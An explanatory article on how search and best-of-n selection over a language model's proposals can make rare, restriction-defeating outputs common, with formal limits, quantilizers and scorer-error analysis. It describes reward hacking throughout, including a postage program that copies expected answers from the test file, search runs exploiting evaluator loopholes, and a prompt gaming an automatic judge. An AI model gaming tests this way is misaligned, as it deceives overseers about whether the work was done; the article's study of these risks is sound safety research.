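# Learned proposal networks combined with search, from AlphaZero to best-of-n sampling

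## What these systems are and where their restrictions sit

In many AI systems, a learned model proposes moves, answers or programs, and a search procedure or scoring rule picks which one to use. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero work this way, as do language-model systems that sample many answers and return the best one, and systems that improve code over many generations.

Selecting among a model's proposals can produce an output that the model alone would rarely produce. In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and in the second game it played what Go players now call Move 37. *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's own account of the program, puts the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000 and credits it with helping to win the game. Such a surprise is welcome in Go, but less welcome when the rare proposal is one that the designers wanted to rule out.

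### A hundred programs and a test suite

Suppose a company needs a program that calculates postage. It asks a language model for 100 versions, runs each against 20 tests, and keeps the version that passes the most. Ninety-nine versions calculate postage, and the best of them passes 18 tests. The other version copies the expected answers from the testers' file. It passes all 20 tests, so the company uses it.

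The language model here is the *policy*, or proposer. A policy is a learned model that gives each possible move, answer or action a probability, and the system draws from it. Each of the 100 programs is a *candidate*. A *scorer* is anything that rates candidates, such as the test suite, a value network (which estimates who is winning a game), a reward model (which predicts the answer people would prefer), a simulator or a proof checker. A scorer that judges whether a candidate is correct or acceptable, as the test suite does, is also a *verifier*. *Selection* is the step that uses the scores to decide which candidate the system uses. The *base rate* of a kind of candidate is the probability that a single draw from the policy produces one. If the model writes an answer-copying program once in a thousand attempts, the base rate of such programs is 0.001.

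Producing a good candidate and picking it out are separate abilities. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents choosing among their own attempts by judging each one alone, comparing two at a time, or taking a majority vote. More attempts made it more likely that at least one was right, but the agents could not reliably identify it. A rare proposal must likewise appear among the candidates and then be selected.

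It has to win on the *proxy score*, the score the system selects by, which in the example is the number of tests passed. The *true score* is the quality the designers want, here the right postage for every parcel. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the true score an idealization that people approximate in practice with independent tests or expert review. *Reward hacking* is a high proxy score gained through the scorer's errors, without the quality the score was meant to measure. Wahi describes a production system whose developers used an automatic judge to grade its explanations. A revised prompt made the system adopt vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

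A *restriction* is a limit the designers want respected, such as "do not read the answer file". A *restriction-defeating proposal* is a candidate that gains a high score by breaking or getting round a restriction. This overlaps with reward hacking, but reward hacking can also happen without breaking a restriction, as when an answer raises its reward-model score by being long-winded.

Scorers can also miss ordinary mistakes. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for programming contests that generates a large set of programs for each problem. It discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, groups the rest by behavior and submits at most ten. Li and colleagues found that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the tests in existing contest datasets were wrong. Their own dataset, with extra tests, cut that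 share to 4%.

### Three families of system

**Tree search in games.** *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. One neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A move's probability before any search is its *prior*, which *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) likens to a "first glance" at the board. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) then explores sequences of moves and spends more effort on the promising ones. A move with a tiny prior is searched little until its results look good. In match play the program makes the move that the search visited most. The prior lets AlphaZero search very selectively. It examined about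 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games.

**Best-of-n sampling** draws n candidates independently from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The method entered language-model work through summarization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) collected more than 64,000 human comparisons between summaries and trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer. The reward model was mainly used to train the policy further, but it could also rank a batch of sampled summaries without more training. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) applied best-of-n to a model that answers questions by browsing the web, keeping the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.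 They preferred answers from a model trained against the reward model to that same baseline 58% of the time.

Best-of-n is now a routine way to use computing power. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can generate several responses at once and let the user pick one, according to a company announcement quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on OpenAI's user forum. Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, used tests to select among eight programs from a model with 7 billion parameters. With this selection, the model essentially matched a 32-billion-parameter model on one coding benchmark and beat it on three others.

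At the larger end, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 agents on each of 12 tasks, from fast graphics-chip code to formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could call a scorer during that time. They explain the gain from keeping the best of several runs with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run picked at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two scores 7.1 on average, and the best of all five scores 9. In their experiments the gain flattened out, and 50 agents reached 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 agents brought.

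**Evolutionary program search.** These systems create new programs by modifying earlier ones that scored well. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system of this kind. It starts from a few simple programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator (ordinary code, usually supplied by the user) runs and scores the new versions, and the high scorers are used to produce later programs. The language model's weights don't change, but the programs it is given do, so a trick that scores well once can shape every later generation. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a similar loop to a combinatorics problem, finding grids of zeros and ones that hold as many ones as possible without containing a forbidden pattern.

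### Where a restriction can sit

The postage company has four ways to keep programs away from the answer file. It can rely on the model's habits, take points off for reading the file, throw out any program that reads it, or put the file out of reach. Having more candidates affects each method differently.

**In the policy.** The model may have learned in training that reading answer files is wrong, and so seldom writes a program that does it. This restriction is only a low base rate of violations. Wahi points out that a standard language model gives every sequence of words its settings allow a positive probability, however small. Drawing more programs doesn't change the base rate, but it raises the chance that the batch contains a violation. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a single program will almost certainly be clean, but a batch of 100 contains a violation about one time in ten,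 and a batch of 5,000 nearly always does. Best-of-n cannot return an output that has zero probability under the policy, because every output is a draw from the policy.

The company could put the restriction in the score by subtracting points from any program that opens the file. Georgiev and colleagues use the same arrangement in a mathematical problem, which is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of length four. The score is the number of links minus a penalty for each forbidden shape. Generating more candidates doesn't change the penalty, but it gives the system more chances to find a case where breaking the rule adds more points than the penalty removes. If copying the answers gains a program two tests and the penalty is one point, the program scores higher by copying.

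Drawing more candidates can also help the designers. A larger batch may contain an honest program that passes all 20 tests, and with the penalty in place that program outscores the copier. The outcome depends on how the scorer ranks the candidates. Wahi notes that if a scorer adds the same constant to every candidate's score, every score is wrong but the order is still right, so drawing more candidates does no harm.

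In practice the order is often wrong near the top. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites a common pattern in best-of-n, in which performance rises with n and then falls. For the same reason, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Frauen, 2026) offers a rule that raises n only as far as the data support an improvement over the plain policy.

A restriction can sit in a filter, which removes offending candidates before selection, however high they score. If the filter catches every violation, drawing more candidates only adds more acceptable ones. If it misses a fixed share, the expected number of violations that get through grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and the system will select one if it scores highest. For example, a company that rejects every program containing the answer file's name would miss one that builds the name from fragments.

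Designers also have a reason to avoid hard cut-offs. Georgiev and colleagues worked on a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another. They considered counting the touching cylinders and scoring any illegal arrangement as minus infinity, which amounts to a filter. A smoother score, based on distances, made the search faster and more successful. An evolutionary search relies on information about which failures are near misses, which a filter discards.

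**A restriction can sit in the environment.** The company could keep the answer file on another machine, for example. AlphaZero's ban on illegal moves is also of this kind. Silver and colleagues gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, and it sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before the search begins, so it cannot move a rook diagonally however many simulations it runs.

Outside board games, restrictions in the environment are less certain to hold. The documentation for OpenAI's *Codex* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that typically confines the agent to its current workspace, with network access off by default. A separate approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask the user. The sandbox is a restriction in the environment, while the approval step is closer to a filter, with a person as the verifier. More attempts cannot get the agent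 out of a sandbox that works as intended, but they are more likely to find a gap between the intended environment and the one actually built. Permissions can also change. Wahi warns against treating a new instruction as a small edit to a prompt if it also grants access to files that include the answer key.

A losing candidate can do harm if the system carries it out before making a selection. Rejecting a bad summary is enough to prevent any effect, but rejecting a sequence of actions doesn't restore a database the agent deleted while trying it. One way to avoid this is to test candidates on a model that predicts their results, as in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), where an agent tries up to 16 whole sequences of actions this way. A simulator scores the predicted outcomes, and only the winning sequence is carried out in the real environment.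 With GPT-5.4 as the agent, success on the AppWorld benchmark rose from 52.3% with one sequence to 65.3% with sixteen. However, the choice of winner now depends on how good the predictions are.

### The question and the evidence

Whether the system uses a proposal that the policy almost never makes depends on the proposal's base rate, how many candidates the system draws or explores, and where the scorer ranks the proposal among the other candidates.

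Given those quantities, researchers can calculate the consequences exactly. For example, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved an upper bound on the *KL divergence* (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) between best-of-n and the plain policy. But researchers can't learn from a proof how often a real model proposes a violation. In game-playing systems, they can compare the network's prior over moves with the move the search chose, but an unlikely move in Go doesn't break any restriction. Controlled experiments that vary only the number of candidates give the best evidence about cause, but usually in simpler settings than the ones people worry about.

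Observing working systems fills part of that gap. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their own runs, in which the search exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Such reports show that this happens, but they seldom show how often, or whether fewer candidates would have prevented it. Design arguments use a system's structure to predict what it would do with a stronger policy or a longer search. They can cover systems nobody has built yet, but their conclusions are only as secure as their assumptions about the policy and the scorer.

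## How selection makes a rare proposal common

If one in every 10,000 programs written by the postage company's model copies the expected answers, the base rate of copying is p = 1/10,000. The probability that a single program doesn't copy is 1 − p, so the probability that none of n independent programs copies is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If copiers always outscore honest programs, best-of-n sampling selects a copier whenever the n samples include one, so the same formula gives the chance that the company uses a copier.

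| Programs drawn (n) | Chance that a copier appears, and wins if copiers always score highest | Increase over one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | none |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10-fold |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.5-fold |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 952-fold |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6,321-fold |

While np is well below 1, the chance that a batch contains at least one copier is close to np, so it grows in proportion to n. It then levels off, because some batches contain several copiers while others contain none. A 50% chance takes about 6,900 draws, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000.

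Real models show the same growth. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 random draws per request, 74% had received at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one flag for 63% of requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge errs less often than that. No scorer chose among the answers, so the experiment measured only whether a harmful one appeared.

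### The n-fold limit

A copier need not have the top score. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular output, assuming no ties. It is the share of draws that score no higher than the output, raised to the power n, minus the share that score strictly lower, also raised to the power n. For a copier with the top score, the two shares are 1 and 1 − p, which gives the formula above.

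The result changes if 1% of the model's programs are honest and outscore the copier. With 100 draws, the chance of using the copier is 0.37%, or 37 times the base rate. With 1,000 draws it is 0.0004%, far below the base rate, because the batch almost always contains a better honest program.

However the outputs are ranked, best-of-n sampling returns a given kind of output with probability at most np. Here p is the base rate, the probability that a single draw is of that kind. The system can return that kind of output only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the n individual probabilities, which is np.

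This proof assumes nothing about the scorer, so the limit holds even if an adversary designed the scorer. The draws don't need to be independent, as long as each one, taken alone, has base rate p. If p is zero, so is np, and selection never produces a behavior the policy could not produce. However, the base rate must cover every version of the behavior. If there are a million ways to copy the answers, p is the sum of their probabilities, which can be much larger than the probability of the one version the testers had in mind.

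A cleverer way of choosing among the draws can't avoid this limit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Block and Polyanskiy that covers every such method. Roughly, if most of a target distribution's probability is on outputs that are more than M times as likely under the target as under the policy, then imitating the target closely takes at least M draws.

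### What the KL divergence leaves out

Researchers usually describe the effect of selection with a single number, the KL divergence. It is the average, over the outputs that the new system returns, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and it is in nats if the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for two draws and 5.9 nats for a thousand.

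The formula comes from ranking the policy's outputs by score. Let u be the share of draws that an output beats. If the policy has very many possible outputs and no two scores tie, selection multiplies an output's probability by n × u^(n − 1), which is n at the top of the ranking and close to zero at the bottom. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the factor averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

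Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which Stiennon and colleagues and others had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n draws rarely repeat an output, as with long texts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound under weaker assumptions and showed that it becomes an equality when there are infinitely many outputs with distinct, continuously distributed scores.

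Because the KL divergence is an average, it barely changes when a rare output becomes much more likely but stays rare. Beirami and colleagues also consider a model with five outputs, of which the highest-scoring has probability one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. With 100 draws, the divergence is about 1.4 nats, nearly all of it from the second-best output, which the system returns 99% of the time. The best output becomes almost 100 times as likely but contributes only 0.05 nats.

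This matters when developers use KL divergence as a safety limit. When training against a reward model, they commonly penalize divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that raising an event from probability p to a small but much larger probability a requires a divergence of approximately a × log(a/p) nats. Making a one-in-a-million event happen 1% of the time therefore takes less than a tenth of a nat. A limit of 0.19 nats, the best-of-n formula's value for n = 2, would allow a training method to raise that event's probability to about 2%, an increase of more than 20,000-fold. Best-of-two itself can at most double it.

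Making a very rare output more common can require a large KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues used an optimization algorithm to find text that a reward model scored highly. The highest-scoring text they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2 and raise the average reward only slightly. Best-of-n would never find such a text with any practical number of draws.

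*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that an outcome that is impossible under the original policy stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. The same is true of best-of-n. For rare outcomes, the n-fold limit is much stronger than a limit on KL divergence, because it caps the largest ratio between new and old probabilities instead of an average. Mroueh connects the two limits through the Rényi divergences, a family of measures with an adjustable weight on large ratios. As that weight increases, the measure approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, and Mroueh's bound for best-of-n approaches log n.

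### Selection compared with retraining and prompting

Wahi compares selection with two other ways developers can change a system's outputs: retraining the model and rewriting its prompt. Retraining can make a behavior common that the original model would hardly ever produce, and the change then applies to every later input. A one-line instruction in the prompt can do the same. Neither method has a built-in limit like the n in best-of-n sampling, but developers can read a changed prompt more easily than changed weights.

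Wahi works through an exact example with five possible outputs. The policy produces the rarest one 0.5% of the time, and the scorer rates it highest even though its true score is only 0.10. With best-of-n, the average true score rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at eight draws, then falls toward 0.10 as the rarest output becomes the one usually selected. Wahi models retraining with a formula, which gives a similar rise and fall, from a peak of 0.67 to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Wahi models prompting as a shift of the policy in one direction by a limited distance, and the average true score ends at 0.60.

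The limited method looks safest here because the scorer's mistake lies far from the policy's usual behavior. Wahi then moved the scorer's largest mistake to the most common output. Selection and the retraining formula did worse than the plain policy as they favored that output more, and the prompting stand-in also fell, to a true score of 0.04. A small n protects against rare mistakes but does little when the mistake is on an output that the policy already produces half the time.

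Distance from the original policy therefore doesn't determine which method is more exposed to a bad scorer. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy 0.013 nats away gains more from a scoring error than one 0.280 nats away, because the nearer policy moves toward the output that the scorer overrates. These examples use invented numbers, so they show that this can happen, but not how often it does in real systems.

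### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a method whose main purpose is to limit probability ratios. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted policy by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the policy, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches taking the highest-scoring output that the policy can produce.

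The outputs in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the policy. The quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q so that they add up to 1, and gives every other output a probability of zero. No output's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/q. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this also holds for an output that straddles the cut-off.

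The same cap applies to expected harm, provided harm is never negative. Expected harm is the sum of each output's probability times the harm it does, so if no probability rises more than 1/q-fold, neither does the sum. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times the expected harm of its policy, even if the designers don't know which outputs are harmful. The same argument works for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q.

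The two methods also behave similarly in practice. A designer can run a quantilizer by drawing outputs until one scores above the cut-off, a procedure that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. It takes 1/q draws on average, and its KL divergence is log(1/q), about one nat more than best-of-n with the same number of draws. Suppose copiers have a base rate of one in 10,000 and always score highest. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 returns a copier 10% of the time, against 9.5% for the best of 1,000. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n a simpler method that is almost as good. A quantilizer is safer than best-of-n sampling with a large n mainly because its designer chooses a moderate q.

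Taylor also proved that, among all methods that keep probability ratios under a given cap, quantilizing achieves the highest expected proxy score. *When to use quantilization* explains why a designer would want such a cap. If a method puts far more weight on some action than the trusted policy does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. A system that maximizes its score minus a penalty for unusual actions doesn't avoid this problem, because it can still take the same action every time.

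Carey shows that the guarantee fails if the effects that the designers left out of the score can include unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms. The average of these effects under the policy may then look acceptable only because rare, very good actions offset rare, very bad ones, and a quantilizer might keep the bad actions and drop the good ones.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using human play as the trusted policy. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. Agents trained to maximize the score exploited its flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on the true score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which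 Taylor's guarantee applies. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best human games, and they only approximated the distribution that the guarantee covers.

### Many decisions in a row

A coding agent takes many actions before it finishes a task, and designers can select among complete attempts or among single actions. If they run n complete attempts and keep the best, selection can make a particular sequence of actions at most n times as likely. If they instead draw n possible actions at each step and keep the best, the increases can multiply across steps.

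The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Keeping the best of n candidates at each step can make each step up to n times as likely, so it can make a sequence of T steps up to n^T times as likely. Suppose an agent can reach the answer file only by taking three unusual actions in a row, and the policy takes each of them one time in 100. Without selection, the agent reaches the file once in a million attempts. Keeping the best of 100 complete attempts raises this to at most one in 10,000. Keeping the best of 100 actions at each of the three steps raises it to about 25%, if the scorer always ranks the unusual action highest. Both procedures draw 300 actions.

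The 25% figure requires a scorer that rewards the early actions, which achieve nothing by themselves. A test suite that runs only on the finished program gives them no credit, but a value network might if it has learned that the positions they produce lead to high scores.

The limit is less alarming for violations that take only one action. If the chance of drawing a violating action is at most p at each step, whatever came before it, then T steps of best-of-n produce a violation with probability at most T × n × p. With 200 steps, ten draws per step and p equal to one in a million, this limit is 0.2%.

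Beirami and colleagues note that blockwise best-of-n, which selects step by step among short continuations instead of whole answers, generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many draws. With this method, however, n no longer caps how much the probability of a whole answer can rise. Retraining a policy on its own selected outputs can similarly compound the increase, since each round starts from the base rate that the previous round raised.

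Quantilizers have the same problem. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* attributes this to harms from separate episodes, such as days of stock trading, which can combine into something worse. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to settings where each action affects the next situation. It replaces Taylor's arbitrary unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward function, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy under that assumption.

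### What the limit needs in order to reassure

A limit of np is reassuring only if the designers know that p is well below 1/n. If the postage company draws 1,000 programs and wants at most a 1% chance of using a copier, it needs a base rate of at most one in 100,000. Checking this by hand would be slow. If the company inspects N programs and finds no copiers, it can be 95% confident only that the base rate is below about 3/N, so it would have to inspect about 300,000 programs without finding one.

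Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. Researchers alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Angell and colleagues altered models by adding a vector to their internal activations, and estimated harmful-output rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead and tested events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling with the same computing power.

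These estimates are still rough. In tests on GPT-2 with 128 samples per estimate, Yang and colleagues found that 95% of estimates for events in that group fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. They also had to use small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, so that they could check the answers. If the altered model rarely produces one of the original's kinds of misbehavior, most estimates will be too low, and anyone relying on np will underestimate the risk. A designer who wants a safety margin should therefore multiply the estimate by at least its likely factor of error before comparing it with 1/n.

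Another approach is to extrapolate from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many queries was to produce an unwanted behavior. The highest probability grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

A base rate may be accurate only for the exact input on which it was measured. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword harmful requests without trying to get past the target's safeguards. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was five in a trillion. Of 25 rewordings, the one most likely to produce a harmful answer had an estimated chance of 1.5 in 1,000. With 100 draws, the n-fold limit on the chance of a harmful answer is one in two billion for the original wording and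 15% for that rewording.

The draws must also come from the policy that the designers measured. Wahi notes that if a developer optimizes a prompt and then applies best-of-n, the KL bound limits the distance from the model with the new prompt, but doesn't directly limit the distance from the model with the old one. The n-fold limit is also relative to the model with the new prompt. In an evolutionary search, the prompts change every generation, and the base rate can change too. Even a company that draws a single batch has to measure the rate again if it changes the prompt, the sampling settings or the tools the model can use.

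## When errors in the scorer decide the winner

The n-fold limit on best-of-n sampling holds for every scorer, so a designer can't use it to predict which outputs selection will make more likely. A perfect scorer would favor the best outputs, but real scorers make mistakes, and a candidate is more likely to win when the scorer overrates it.

### The winner's curse

Suppose the postage company uses a reward model to choose among 100 help pages that are all equally good. The scores contain random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one point. The page with the highest score wins only because its error is the most positive, so the winning score is too high by 2.5 points on average. With 10,000 pages, it is too high by 3.9 points on average.

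*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the *winner's curse* in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it, so the winner pays too much.

Now suppose the pages also differ in quality, with the same one-point spread, and the errors are unrelated to quality. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the winner among 100 pages scores about 3.5 points above average, and the winner among 10,000 scores about 5.4 points above. In each case, half of that lead is real quality and half is error. The winning score overestimates the page's quality, but the larger batch still yields a better page. Selection does harm only if these assumptions about the errors fail, for example if the scorer makes larger mistakes on bad outputs than on good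 ones, or makes rare mistakes so large that no real difference in quality can match them.

### Right and wrong answers compete at the top

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies problems that have a definite right answer but where a reward model chooses among the samples. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. If the policy is right with probability p, a batch of n contains about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. As n grows, only the upper tail of each group's scores affects the result.

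Their theory assumes independent draws and continuous score distributions. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws. Two facts about the scores then fix how accuracy starts and where it ends up, which gives four typical patterns:

| A random right answer outscores a random wrong one | Group that dominates the upper tail | Accuracy as n grows |
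|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Right answers | Rises toward 100% |
| Less than half the time | Right answers | Falls, then rises toward 100% |
| More than half the time | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls toward zero |
| Less than half the time | Wrong answers | Falls toward zero |

A designer who tests only small batches will mistake the third pattern, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking, for steady improvement.

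If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, reward hacking occurs when right answers score higher on average (μc > μw) but wrong answers vary more (σw > σc). The largest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). With few draws the higher average wins, but the part that depends on σ keeps growing, so eventually the group with the larger spread wins. Setting the two maxima equal, and ignoring the difference in group sizes, gives the crossover

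n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If right answers score one point higher on average, the crossover is at about 260 samples when the spreads differ by 0.3 and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. A designer would have to measure the spreads very accurately to know which applies.

The formula also ignores how rare wrong answers are. Yano and colleagues give a corrected equation that replaces n with the expected number of answers in each group. With spreads of 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, and the same one-point gap in averages, the corrected crossover is at about 520 samples if half of the answers are wrong, about a million if 10% are wrong, and about two billion if 1% are wrong. Yano and colleagues left the correction out of their stopping rule because it made little difference to accuracy in their tests, but it makes an enormous difference for a rare proposal that defeats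 a restriction.

Even the corrected figures are rough. The approximation puts the largest of 260 normal draws 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, but the true average is about 2.8, so the two maxima are equal only at some number of samples above n*. Accuracy also doesn't peak exactly at n*, although the observed peak was close to it in simulations with normally distributed scores.

An imperfect scorer also slows improvement when right answers dominate the highest scores. With a perfect scorer and a policy that is right 1% of the time, the chance of failure falls from 37% at 100 draws to 0.004% at 1,000. With an imperfect scorer whose scores are normally distributed, the chance of failure falls only roughly as a power of n, the number of draws. If right and wrong answers have the same average score and the right answers' scores have 1.2 times the spread, ten times as many draws cut the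 failure rate by less than a factor of three.

To study real scores, Yano and colleagues took 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, from mathematics, formal proof and programming contests. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each pairing. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. About 71% of individual cases met both parts of the condition for reward hacking.

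The crossover can require very large samples, so the 71% figure doesn't mean that accuracy falls that often at practical sample sizes. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192, but it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the subset of problems where reward hacking occurred. Normal distributions also fit the scores only loosely. On one set of mathematics problems scored by a reward model called RAMO, the right answers' scores passed a test of fit to a normal distribution for 47% of problems, and to a skewed distribution with adjustable tails for 81%.

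Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no answer key. Once the system has at least 32 scores, it fits two overlapping bell curves to them and treats the curve with the higher average as the scores of the right answers. It stops drawing answers if the other curve is wider and the estimated n* is no larger than the number drawn so far. It then returns the highest-scoring answer.

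The rule reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy on the reward-hacking problems fell from 19.0% at 32 samples to 5.7% at 8,192. With the stopping rule, it fell only to 11.6%, using 32% less compute. The rule can do harm when wrong answers have the higher average score but right answers dominate the upper tail. It then mislabels the two curves and stops before accuracy recovers. Only 1.4% of cases fit this pattern.

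The rule is weak against rare violations. If one program in 10,000 copies the expected answers, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 do, in which case the fitted curves describe only ordinary programs. A program that copies the answers gets the highest score as soon as it appears.

### Tuning the strength of selection

Many outputs are better or worse instead of simply right or wrong, so Khalaf and colleagues allow a graded true score. They rank the policy's outputs by proxy score and treat the true score as a function of an output's place in that ranking. Raising n makes outputs near the top of the ranking more likely to be selected. They conclude that, as n grows, the average true score either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once, which gives the same four shapes as the table above.

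Khalaf and colleagues state this result for any bounded true score, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose the good outputs are those in the bottom 40% of the proxy ranking and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The chance of selecting a good output is then 49% with one draw, 31% with the best of three, 71% with the best of 25 and only 2% with the best of 400, so the curve turns twice. The result does hold if the true score turns at most once along the ranking, for instance by rising up to the 95th percentile and then falling. Under that condition, a designer who finds a peak in the curve can be sure it is the only one.

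When there is a single peak, the designer can calculate where it is. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and solves for the setting with the highest average true score. It can tune n, or it can tune a gentler method called *soft best-of-n sampling*, which draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

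Suppose a batch contains one copier that passes 20 tests and 99 honest programs that each pass 18. Ordinary best-of-n always picks the copier. Soft best-of-n picks it 7% of the time with λ = 1 and 80% of the time with λ = 3. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which proxy score and true score are no longer positively correlated among the outputs soft best-of-n would select. Raising λ past that point lowers the average true score.

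They also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of candidates (one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ) and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For a given average proxy score, its KL divergence from the original policy is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible. A version of the n-fold limit still applies, with n replaced by the average number of draws, μ + 1.

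In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy score equal to the true score except at the very top, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection averaged a true score 10% higher than best-of-n from about 50 draws onward. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as true, and in some runs they added 25% noise to the training labels. Where reward hacking appeared, tuning kept the true score at its peak. Where the proxy score conflicted with the true score from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which means sampling from the policy without any selection.

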